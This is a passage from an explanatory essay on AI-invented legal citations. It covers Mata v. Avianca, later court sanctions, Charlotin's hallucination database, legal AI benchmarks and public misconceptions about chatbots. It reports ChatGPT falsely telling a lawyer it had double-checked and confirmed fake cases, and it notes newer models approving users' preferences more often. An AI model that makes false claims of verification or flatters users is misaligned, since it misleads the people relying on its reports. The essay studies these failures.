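One failed search has raised the chance from 1 percent to about a third. But for someone who is certain that the source never invents anything, the chance starts at zero and stays there however many searches fail. That person can only conclude that something is wrong with the search.

Schwartz had some reason to doubt his own searches. Fastcase gave him little access to federal cases, and he thought some cases were not on Google, according to Matthew Russell Lee's courtroom notes in *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*. But he also knew of free websites that display a published decision when someone enters its citation. It also made no sense to think *Varghese* was unpublished, because its citation placed it in the *Federal Reporter*. Schwartz testified that he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department", but Castel did not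 believe that a lawyer with Schwartz's experience would think so.

He had similar explanations for other oddities. When he asked ChatGPT for a full decision and got text labeled a "brief excerpt", he assumed it was highlighting the lines most relevant to his query. He told Castel that one opinion was confusing because the excerpts came from different parts of it. Each explanation would make sense if ChatGPT were a search engine with somewhat poor output.

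Schwartz had a strong motive to claim ignorance, so his testimony needs some caution. Castel rejected his claim that, shortly before the order of 4 May, he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, understood that the court couldn't find the cases, and failed to find two of them himself. Willison suspected before the hearing that the copies filed in April might be a cover-up, because he found it difficult to get ChatGPT to produce such a detailed *Varghese*. But a forger would probably have removed the arrow from the screenshots. Castel did not find that Schwartz knew the cases were fake when he wrote the March brief, and the simplest explanation for that brief is still that he trusted ChatGPT.

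Schwartz had evidently missed OpenAI's warnings. Willison reports that in May 2023 every ChatGPT page had a footer warning that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". According to Lee's notes, Schwartz's lawyer told the court that there were no disclaimers. The footer may have been different in February, but Willison thinks users rarely read such text anyway.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

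Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and it replied that they were real too. Reason, a magazine that hosts the Volokh Conspiracy law blog, printed the exchange in *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023).

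ChatGPT had not double-checked anything. Willison points out that people asked whether they are sure often say they have checked, so a claim to have checked is a likely continuation of the conversation. The second answer came from the same parameters as the first, with no new information about the case. Walters and Wilder cite five other publications in which ChatGPT often answered wrongly when asked whether its references were real.

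In late May, Willison also asked GPT-3.5 for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic one, and sometimes it apologised that it "couldn't find any information or details about the case". The apology was the better answer, but its wording wrongly suggests that GPT-3.5 had searched for the case. Someone who got that reply might well keep believing that ChatGPT looks things up.

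Schwartz gave two conflicting accounts of when he asked these questions, and Castel counted the conflict against him. In his affidavit of 25 May, Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implies that he had relied on the assurance. In his declaration of 6 June, he wrote that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

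### The *Varghese* opinion

The opinion that ChatGPT produced for *Varghese* is a good example of how a confabulation can combine true and false details. Castel compared it with official records:

| Detail in the opinion | What it really refers to |
|---|---|
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham of the Eleventh Circuit | All are real, but Higginbotham is a Fifth Circuit judge |
| Docket number 18-13694 | *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
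| Its own citation, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

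The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that nobody named Varghese had been a party in a case before the court since its electronic filing system began in 2010.

The predictable parts of the false citations are often right, as in the invented *Dunmore* citation. *Varghese* and two other fake federal opinions contain eight false citations for which Castel gives the year of the real decision at the cited place in the reporter. All eight give the same year as the real decision, and four give the same court.

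Two of the citations in *Varghese* also look like real ones that the model had partly learned. The real *Zicherman*, a Supreme Court case, is in volume 516 of the *United States Reports*, but ChatGPT put it in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. The real *In re BDC 56 LLC* is in volume 330 of the *Federal Reporter*, but ChatGPT put it in volume 330 of the *Bankruptcy Reporter*. Neither real decision deals with the question Schwartz was researching.

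Some of the citations in *Varghese* have the right name and number but are misused. *In re Rimstat*, for example, is a real decision about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, and has nothing to do with whether a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit. Someone who looked up the citation would find a real case, and would have to read it to discover the error.

A reader can see without any research that the opinion's story is inconsistent. It starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who complains that an airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which usually means selling off a debtor's property, as a tactical response to losing in the lower court. The opinion later describes his bankruptcy as Chapter 13, which means a repayment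 plan. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

The other fake opinions have similar faults. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies a treaty on international flights to the real 1991 crash of a flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also refers to a 1992 United bankruptcy, of which Castel found no public record, and lists Alberto Gonzales, a future Attorney General, as one of the airline's lawyers.

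Schwartz had found the cases convincing because they had proper captions, detailed facts, judges from the right places and analysis that "sounded authentic". *Varghese* also decided the exact question he was researching, in his client's favour. According to Lee's notes, he looked up the judge, and that search would have found a real person. Many details in the opinion would pass a check like this, because the names and numbers are each real on their own and only the connections between them are false.

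A check therefore had to test whether the details matched each other, such as whether the docket number belonged to these parties. Avianca's lawyers looked up docket numbers and found that they were for other cases. The judge from the wrong circuit was a weaker clue, since federal judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts. Reading the opinion would have been enough to catch the problem, and Castel thought the opening passages alone should have alerted LoDuca.

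### Why Castel fined the lawyers

On 22 June 2023, Castel ordered Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". But under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, and must stop defending a claim after learning that it has no merit.

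Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Bad faith can include deliberately avoiding the truth. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted their actions soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. Instead they "doubled down" and did not begin to reveal the truth until 25 May.

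LoDuca made no inquiry before signing the brief, swore to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and lied about his vacation. Schwartz knew that he couldn't find *Varghese* but didn't tell the court when LoDuca filed the excerpts. He also claimed that he used ChatGPT only to "supplement" his research, when it was the source of all his substantive arguments. In a footnote, Castel quotes the scene in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* where the March Hare offers Alice more tea and she objects that she hasn't had any yet.

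The lawyers also had to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel did not order them to apologise, because he thought a forced apology would not be sincere. He considered them unlikely to repeat their misconduct, and their firm had already arranged training on AI. He did not make them pay Avianca's legal costs, which the airline had not requested.

The lawyers' own defence showed how easily fake cases can spread. Their counsel had to correct a brief because its first version listed three of the invented decisions in the table of authorities, apparently by accident.

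The firm disagreed with the finding of bad faith. It said its mistake had been "failing to believe that a piece of technology could be making up cases", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. That describes the March brief fairly well, but Castel based the sanction largely on what the lawyers did after others told them the cases could not be found. He also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

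News of the case spread around the world. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the publicity should deter other lawyers. Willison hoped it would keep many professionals from making the same mistake.

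## June 2023 to December 2026: invented cases after the warnings

Two years after the news about *Mata* spread, Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had been naive to hope it would deter other professionals. He linked to a database of the same name, which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had started the month before. The database then listed more than a hundred court decisions. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

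### Charlotin's database

Charlotin teaches lawyers to analyse data. In April 2025 he was discussing the limits of language models when he realised that hardly anyone had counted how often their inventions had appeared in court. Robert writes that Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material an AI program made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he includes some decisions that discuss suspected AI use without confirming it. Most entries involve fake citations, but he counts other invented material too. In the oldest, from April 2023, a Brazilian lawyer sent the country's electoral court a fable he had written with ChatGPT, and the court fined him. The next three involve people who represented themselves, in Western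 Australia, Manchester and Maine, and *Mata* is the fifth.

The list grew quickly. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* counted 129 cases from 12 countries. Around the end of that year, Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at about 712, with some 90 percent of the decisions written in 2025. In June 2026, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reported 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. By 10 October 2026, the list had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal software.

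In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". But cases may have peaked in the first quarter of 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for that quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds decisions late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the whole database at 719 in January, so it was missing roughly a quarter of the older decisions it now lists. If the third quarter's figure is missing the same share, the true figure is about 490, which is more than Charlotin has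 found for the first quarter. His searches have probably improved since January, so the gap should be smaller now, but the low figure for the fourth quarter in particular is too recent to rely on.

The cases are also dated by decision, not by filing. In two of the cases described below, the judge ruled seven or eight months after the lawyers filed their briefs, so a peak in early 2026 may reflect how people used chatbots in mid-2025.

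The database leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision. It covers the United States best because American court records are the easiest to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 British cases by late October, but it includes suspected ones.

Some fake citations may not come from AI. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced them. The court held that lawyers must read what they cite, wherever they got it.

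Even a complete list would not show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose people file 1,000 such briefs in one year and 5 percent contain an invented case. The next year they file 10,000, and 1 percent do. The number of bad briefs has doubled from 50 to 100, although the rate has fallen. Use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, so the count would rise even if the filings stayed the same.

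Charlotin himself told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". American courts handle millions of cases a year, so this is fair for the cases that come to light. But the growth shows that publicity about *Mata* did not stop people from filing invented cases.

### Mistaking a chatbot for a search engine

If people filed invented cases because they misunderstood the machine, their explanations should show the misunderstanding, and they should stop once someone corrects it. Michael Cohen's explanation fits the first prediction well. Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, had served a prison sentence and wanted a court to end his supervision early. In November 2023 he heard that his motion should cite a few cases in which courts had granted such requests. He got three from Google's chatbot Bard and emailed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz, who filed them without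 looking them up.

Cohen told the Southern District of New York (2024) that he had understood Bard to be "a super-charged search engine". Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, had used nearly the same words in the same court more than six months earlier. Judge Jesse Furman declined to impose sanctions and thought it would have been irrational for Cohen to supply cases he knew were fake.

According to Fortune (2023), Cohen also said that he had repeatedly used Bard to find accurate information online. Past success is a more ordinary reason to trust Bard than a mistaken theory of how it works. People mostly ask chatbots about things that many others have written about, and the answers are mostly right. But that doesn't tell them much about how well the same program will handle an obscure court ruling.

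Search engines have since made the confusion easier by showing an AI-written answer above the links. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on *Ayinde*, in which a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man suing a London council. She denied using AI to write the document, but said she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The judges didn't believe her, and concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used an AI tool and falsely denied it.

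The court dealt with a second case in the same judgment. A man suing a bank in Qatar had done his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor filed the results without checking them. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client for the law, when clients normally rely on their solicitors. His mistake did not come from a false belief about the AI tools.

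A senior prosecutor made a similar mistake in the High Court in 2026. The *Guardian*, as quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that her imaginary case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", but if the report is right, she really was using a search engine, which returned a page that mixed links with generated text.

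### "I didn't know it could do that"

By 2026, judges had largely stopped accepting ignorance as an excuse. In the Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned the lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees. Kathleen Wilson, for the plaintiff, had used an AI program called First Drafts to draft a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. She said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, or even what a hallucinated case was. Aycock didn't believe her, because the danger was so well known by then. The judge quoted a Fifth Circuit ruling that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

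Widespread publicity doesn't prove that any one lawyer has heard of a problem, so Wilson may have been telling the truth when she testified in January 2026. Her filings two months later are better evidence, because by then she must have known that AI can invent cases. On 16 and 18 March, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained nonexistent cases and statutes, and she admitted that she had again not checked the program's output.

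Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, was better informed. She had attended courses that covered AI, and her firm required lawyers to check what its research software produced, but she still filed four invented citations. She first told the court that the software covered the places where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock asked why she had used it for a Mississippi case, she said it was supposed to cover the region. Aycock found that she had known it wasn't designed for Mississippi law.

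The software supplied cases that looked local, where a database with no Mississippi cases would have returned nothing. Three of the four had a Mississippi city as the defendant, like the case Williams was working on. The fourth had a docket number ending in "SA-DAS". The first set of initials in that court's docket numbers is the judge's, and "SA" also appears in the number of the *Withers* case. The software had apparently attributed an invented decision to Aycock, the judge who would read the brief.

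The Sixth Circuit said in March 2026 that fabrication is most likely where no authority exists. That fits both the software's response to Mississippi questions and *Mata*, where Schwartz had already searched for a supporting case and found none. A lawyer with a weak argument is therefore the most likely to be given invented cases, and has the most reason to welcome them.

Williams argued that her brief had at least stated the law correctly. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500 and barred both from her court for two years. The two local lawyers who had let their names go on the briefs without reading the cases paid $1,000 each. Neither had known that AI was involved, and both had trusted another person, as the solicitor in London had.

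In an Illinois case from December 2025, the filer knew that chatbots hallucinate but not that they also hallucinate case law. A general warning that AI "makes mistakes" could easily leave someone with this misunderstanding, because they may take it to mean wrong dates or bad summaries and still assume that a case cited with a volume and page number is real.

These statements may be unreliable, since people make them when they are facing punishment. Under Rule 11, American courts judge a lawyer's inquiry by what was reasonable, so honest ignorance is no defence. But judges usually have to find bad faith before imposing heavier sanctions, and filers who admit they knew about the danger make that finding easier. Filers therefore have a reason to exaggerate their ignorance. Williams's admissions about her training and her firm's policy are more credible, because they hurt her.

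### Asking the program to check itself

A Louisiana lawyer was using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare a motion when his law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, The Straits Times reports. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, though he also granted part of the motion.

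The lawyer had believed that the corrected output was accurate. He or she knew that the program could be wrong, but evidently thought that it could find its own errors. A clerk would fix a misquotation by opening the decision and copying the right words. A language model can do this only if it has the text of the decision. Otherwise, when asked to fix a quotation, it produces another plausible one, much as ChatGPT assured Schwartz that it had double-checked *Varghese*.

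Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who practised alone, took automated checking further. In June 2025 he filed a brief for a company accused of trademark infringement. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), he said that he found cases through Google and a research service with AI features, ran some of the arguments through that service, put the brief through an AI citation checker, and then "ran [it] through AI to check again". He did not check the citations himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were nonexistent, he replied that the number was 14 out of 60.

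Feldman suggested that the checking programs had introduced the errors. Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that Feldman had used AI to generate the citations and never verified them. Even by Feldman's account, three rounds of automatic checks had let through 14 invented cases, and looking up each one once in a legal database would probably have caught them.

### Filing more after a warning

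Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the false citations two days after the brief appeared. Feldman asked him to run a new draft of the brief for him, which MacMull and the judge understood as a request to check its citations. MacMull refused and told the court. When Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself, Feldman sent a response full of ornate passages about the scribes of ancient Assyria. He also argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and supported this with a quotation that he wrongly attributed to Castel's opinion. Failla found the words in a law firm's online article.

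He had evidently heard of invented cases, since he was citing the best-known example. In August, two weeks before a hearing on sanctions, he proposed a reply brief that cited two nonexistent decisions in *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, one by a trial court and one by an appeals court. He meant a New York decision in a *Himmelstein* case against a different company, and he had cited it correctly in an earlier letter.

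Feldman gave practical reasons for not checking. He had dropped his subscription to a commercial legal database because it cost too much. He could have used one for free at a bar association library, but told Failla that he "didn't have the time". If it takes five minutes to find and skim a case, 60 cases take five hours. A chatbot can write the whole brief in minutes, so checking becomes most of the work, and those hours look like a lot to a small practice.

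On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, which lost the case without a ruling on its defence. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) explains that she found bad faith without finding that Feldman knew the cases were fake, because he was aware of a high probability that his methods would produce false citations and used them anyway. In October she ordered him to pay MacMull $38,877.59 for uncovering the fake cases, after reducing the fees by 10 percent, largely because Feldman had little money.

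Another New York lawyer filed 23 fake citations in an appeal, many of them after his opponents had raised the problem. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, he told the court that 90 percent of his citations were accurate, but a court needs every cited case to exist. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake citations.

A false picture of the machine explains Schwartz and Cohen's mistakes well, and perhaps the Illinois filer's. It doesn't explain Feldman, Williams or Wilson's filings in March. A better explanation for those is that checking took effort and the output looked finished, which is closer to automation bias. Earlier experiments found that bias even in students who knew the aid could fail. The Louisiana lawyer's case falls somewhere between the two explanations.

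Judges chose to describe these few cases at length, and all but one of the filers were current or former lawyers. Most people in the database have never been lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), a promotional article based on an analysis by the company LawDistrict, reports that 60 percent of American cases involve self-represented litigants. Judges seldom ask these litigants what they thought a chatbot was. Many have no legal database to check against and have never heard of *Mata*, so misconceptions about chatbots may well be more common among them than among lawyers.

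### How often the programs get the law wrong

Court decisions show what people filed, but only tests can measure how often a program invents law. Matthew Dahl, Varun Magesh and colleagues published the first large test, *Large Legal Fictions*, in 2024. They took random cases from three levels of the American federal courts and asked four language models 14 kinds of question about them. Some questions were simple, such as whether a case existed or who wrote the opinion. Others were about what the court had decided or whether two cases agreed.

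When a record contained the answer, Dahl and his colleagues compared the model's reply with it. For open questions, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted contradictions as errors. This second method misses mistakes that a model repeats consistently, so it gives a minimum error rate. The share of made-up answers ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Meta's Llama 2. Most models did no better than guessing when asked whether two cases agreed.

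The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court cases. This supports the guess, made in the discussion of the singleton rate, that models are especially weak on routine trial rulings. The researchers also asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled certain decisions that it had never overruled, and the models often gave a year.

Legal publishers sell products that search a database of real cases and give the results to a language model before it answers, a method called retrieval. Some publishers advertised these products as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in 2024 and published the results the next year as *Hallucination-Free?*. They put 202 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw product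 answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated on 33 percent. The company's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17 percent, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent as evidence that retrieval does not prevent hallucination. The rates do show this, but Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates do not measure how often the tools invented cases. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described a test for abortion laws as current after the Supreme Court had abolished it. When asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, the Thomson Reuters product gave a reason, although she had joined the majority.

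A search that finds a real case protects against inventing its name and page number, but the model still has to write what the case says and can get that wrong. This error is harder to catch than an invented case like *Varghese*, because the cited case exists and a hurried lawyer may not check further. Charlotin later tracked how the vendors' advertising changed. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that most of them had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

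Every model in both studies is now several generations old. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared ChatGPT and three smaller legal research products with practising lawyers on about 200 questions. ChatGPT and the legal products each scored about 80 percent for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71 percent. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the comparison doesn't show how much their products had improved. The accuracy scores also don't separate invented cases from incomplete answers.

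A newer analysis covers academic references instead of case law. The researchers took 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says the newest models rarely or never cited nonexistent sources. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared.

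The researchers published this in a blog post, without peer review. The old prompts had been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones, and a lawyer's question about an obscure point of bankruptcy law could still get a worse result. Three quirks had also become stronger: newer models are worse at generating random numbers, favour their own texts more strongly over those by people and other models, and approve of users' preferences more often. A model that tends to approve may not help someone who asks for a case to support a doubtful argument. But the finding agrees with Charlotin's explanation for the recent fall in court cases.

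As fake cases become rarer, other errors may make up more of the total. LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in American cases and classed 53 percent as invented citations, 26 percent as misdescriptions of real cases and 20 percent as false quotations, according to a summary in Legal Reader. Charlotin has also begun to warn of risks beyond hallucinations (Keckley, 2026, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*).

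### Fabricated references in scholarly papers

Researchers, like lawyers, have cited sources that don't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and found at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of them. The company has an interest in finding such errors, but because it scanned every accepted paper, its results can be expressed as a rate, which Charlotin's list can't provide. About 1 percent of the papers contained at least one fabricated reference. These researchers work in the field that builds language models, so one would expect them to know that a model is not a search engine.

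Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, UA.News reports. He thinks the likely cause is wider use of language models, including older ones. This can be true even if the newest models almost never invent a reference, because many people use free or outdated versions and a paper may take a year or more to go from first draft to publication.

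Opposing lawyers are paid to find fault with a brief, and in *Flycatcher* the judge made Feldman pay the lawyer who had exposed his false citations. Peer reviewers usually work for free and focus on a paper's argument and results. They rarely look up every reference, so an invented one is more likely to be published, and other authors may then copy it.

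## 2022 to 2026: how much of the trust came from fiction

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and eleven weeks before the fake cases in *Mata* reached the court, two researchers at the University of Washington suggested why people might trust such a program too much. Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, argue in *All-knowing machines are a fantasy* that decades of science fiction have taught people to expect computers with almost unlimited knowledge and a friendly or "sinisterly detached" voice. They call this computer a "convenient plot device" that gives characters whatever information the writer needs them to have, and warn against treating it as a plan for real technology.

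Mind Matters' *Why We Should Not Trust Chatbots As Sources of Information* (2022) quotes their reasons for considering language models unsuitable as sources of information. One is that a model produces compelling text without understanding it and cannot be accountable for whether it is true. They also object that no complete and correct collection of knowledge exists, and that someone with a question often benefits more from refining it and comparing sources than from getting a single answer. This objection would apply even to a machine that never made things up. They accept that some questions have a simple answer, such as what the scientific name of the Canada goose is (*Branta canadensis*).

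The essay also gives a reason for misplaced trust that could apply to someone who has never seen a science fiction film. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Is SkyNet a Reality or a Plot Device?* (2023), Bender and Shah write that people have only ever had conversations with other people, so they find it hard not to trust a talking machine in the same way.

Fiction contributed to the lawyers' errors only if stories shaped what people expect of intelligent machines, people applied those expectations to chatbots, and they checked the output less as a result. The essay makes this sound plausible but does not test it experimentally.

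### What films teach people to expect of robots

The best evidence that fiction shapes expectations comes from research on robots. For *Great Expectations?* (2019), Horstmann and Krämer first interviewed 13 students about the robots they expected to meet in daily life. Nine brought up robot films, and seven mentioned the fear that robots might rise against humans.

The researchers then surveyed 433 people online, most of them young and well educated. They listed 16 films and series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and asked which of the 25 main robot characters people remembered. People remembered about nine on average. They also rated 30 statements about what robots can do.

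People with more experience of robots expected robots to be more skilled. The standardised coefficient was 0.36, so someone one standard deviation above average in experience scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on expected skills, other things being equal. "Experience" combined knowledge of fictional robots, news reports about real ones and direct contact with them. Fictional robots had the most weight, but the figure does not measure the effect of fiction alone.

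The link between watching films about robots and expecting more of robots may not be an effect of the films. People who love technology probably do more of both. Horstmann and Krämer included enthusiasm for technology in their model and found that it was related to both. Allowing for it makes the result more convincing, but a single survey cannot establish whether the films or the expectations came first.

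The survey also didn't quite cover the skills that matter for an invented citation. One statement was that robots can feel pain, and none of the measures was about trusting a robot's answers. Horstmann and Krämer do mention an earlier survey of more than 2,000 people, most of whom expected robots to be precise, reliable and rational. This is close to the infallible-computer trope, but people could also have got that idea from using real machines such as pocket calculators.

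Fiction can also make people suspicious. In the 2019 survey, people who knew more of the robots that viewers see as bad, such as HAL, were more likely to expect robots to become a threat. The effect was modest, since all the sources of experience together explained only about 5 percent of the differences in such fears.

An earlier survey seems to point the other way. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 older adults about robots they remembered from films. Those who recalled more of them were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled human-like or sympathetic robots had more positive attitudes. According to Penn State, participants could list up to three films; 160 listed one, 129 listed two and 90 listed three. These add up to 379, so the survey lacked the most useful comparison group, people who recalled no robot film. Being less anxious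 about a robot also doesn't mean believing what it says.

Some researchers have blamed fiction for trust in AI more directly. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) examined why people believe an AI's predictions about their own behaviour. Belief in the paranormal and a positive attitude to AI mattered more than thinking style or familiarity with the technology. The paper also says that popular stories of all-knowing AI give people unrealistic ideas, but it cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't test it.

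No published study appears to isolate the effect of fiction on trust in a chatbot's answers. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch scenes with the *Enterprise* computer, with HAL or with no computer, then give everyone the same chatbot answers, some of them false, and count how many each group checked. This would measure only the effect of a few minutes of viewing, whereas Bender and Shah are concerned with decades of it.

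### Does the chatbot look up its answers?

Better evidence shows that what people hear about a chatbot affects how they judge it. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced identical chatbots as, for example, a toddler, an inexperienced teenager or a trained professional. The description changed how warm and competent people found the chatbot, and whether they wanted to use it, both before and after they tried it.

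*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Messages presenting the models as machines or tools changed how much people trusted the models' output, but not which mental capacities people attributed to them. If a short message can change trust, a lifetime of films might too. But the messages in the experiments were explicitly about the chatbot or the model, whereas viewers have to connect the *Enterprise* computer to ChatGPT themselves.

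In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults. They published the data, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?* Asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45 percent said it was looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28 percent chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 21 percent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a person in the background was writing each answer.

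Using chatbots didn't seem to correct these ideas. Among regular users, 27 percent answered correctly and 44 percent chose the database. About half of the public knew that "hallucination" means making things up, while 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. On this question, 52 percent of people who don't use chatbots were right, compared with 49 percent of people who do, but the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and must be larger for each group.

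The 45 percent who said "looking up" are describing the lookup machine with its list of birthdays. The misunderstanding may be a little less common than that, because some people without an opinion will have picked whatever sounded most reasonable, and "guessing" is an unflattering word for a product that usually gets things right. By 2025 some chatbots also searched the web before answering some questions, so "looking up" wasn't entirely wrong.

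Respondents to the survey did not have to say where their ideas about AI came from. A third thought AI learns to write from rules written by programmers, and 23 percent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Both ideas fit Multivac, but they also fit the real computers of its day. Older people were more likely to choose the programmers' rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to know that AI learns from large amounts of text. Older people grew up with both the fiction and the machines of the twentieth century, so the age difference cannot show how much each influenced them.

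Mishra thinks the database idea may cause many problems with AI misinformation, because people who hold it will trust the output too much. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that people's ideas about how a system works affect how much they trust and rely on it. But Mishra's analysis doesn't compare how often people with different ideas about chatbots check the answers, so it doesn't show whether the 45 percent check less than the 28 percent.

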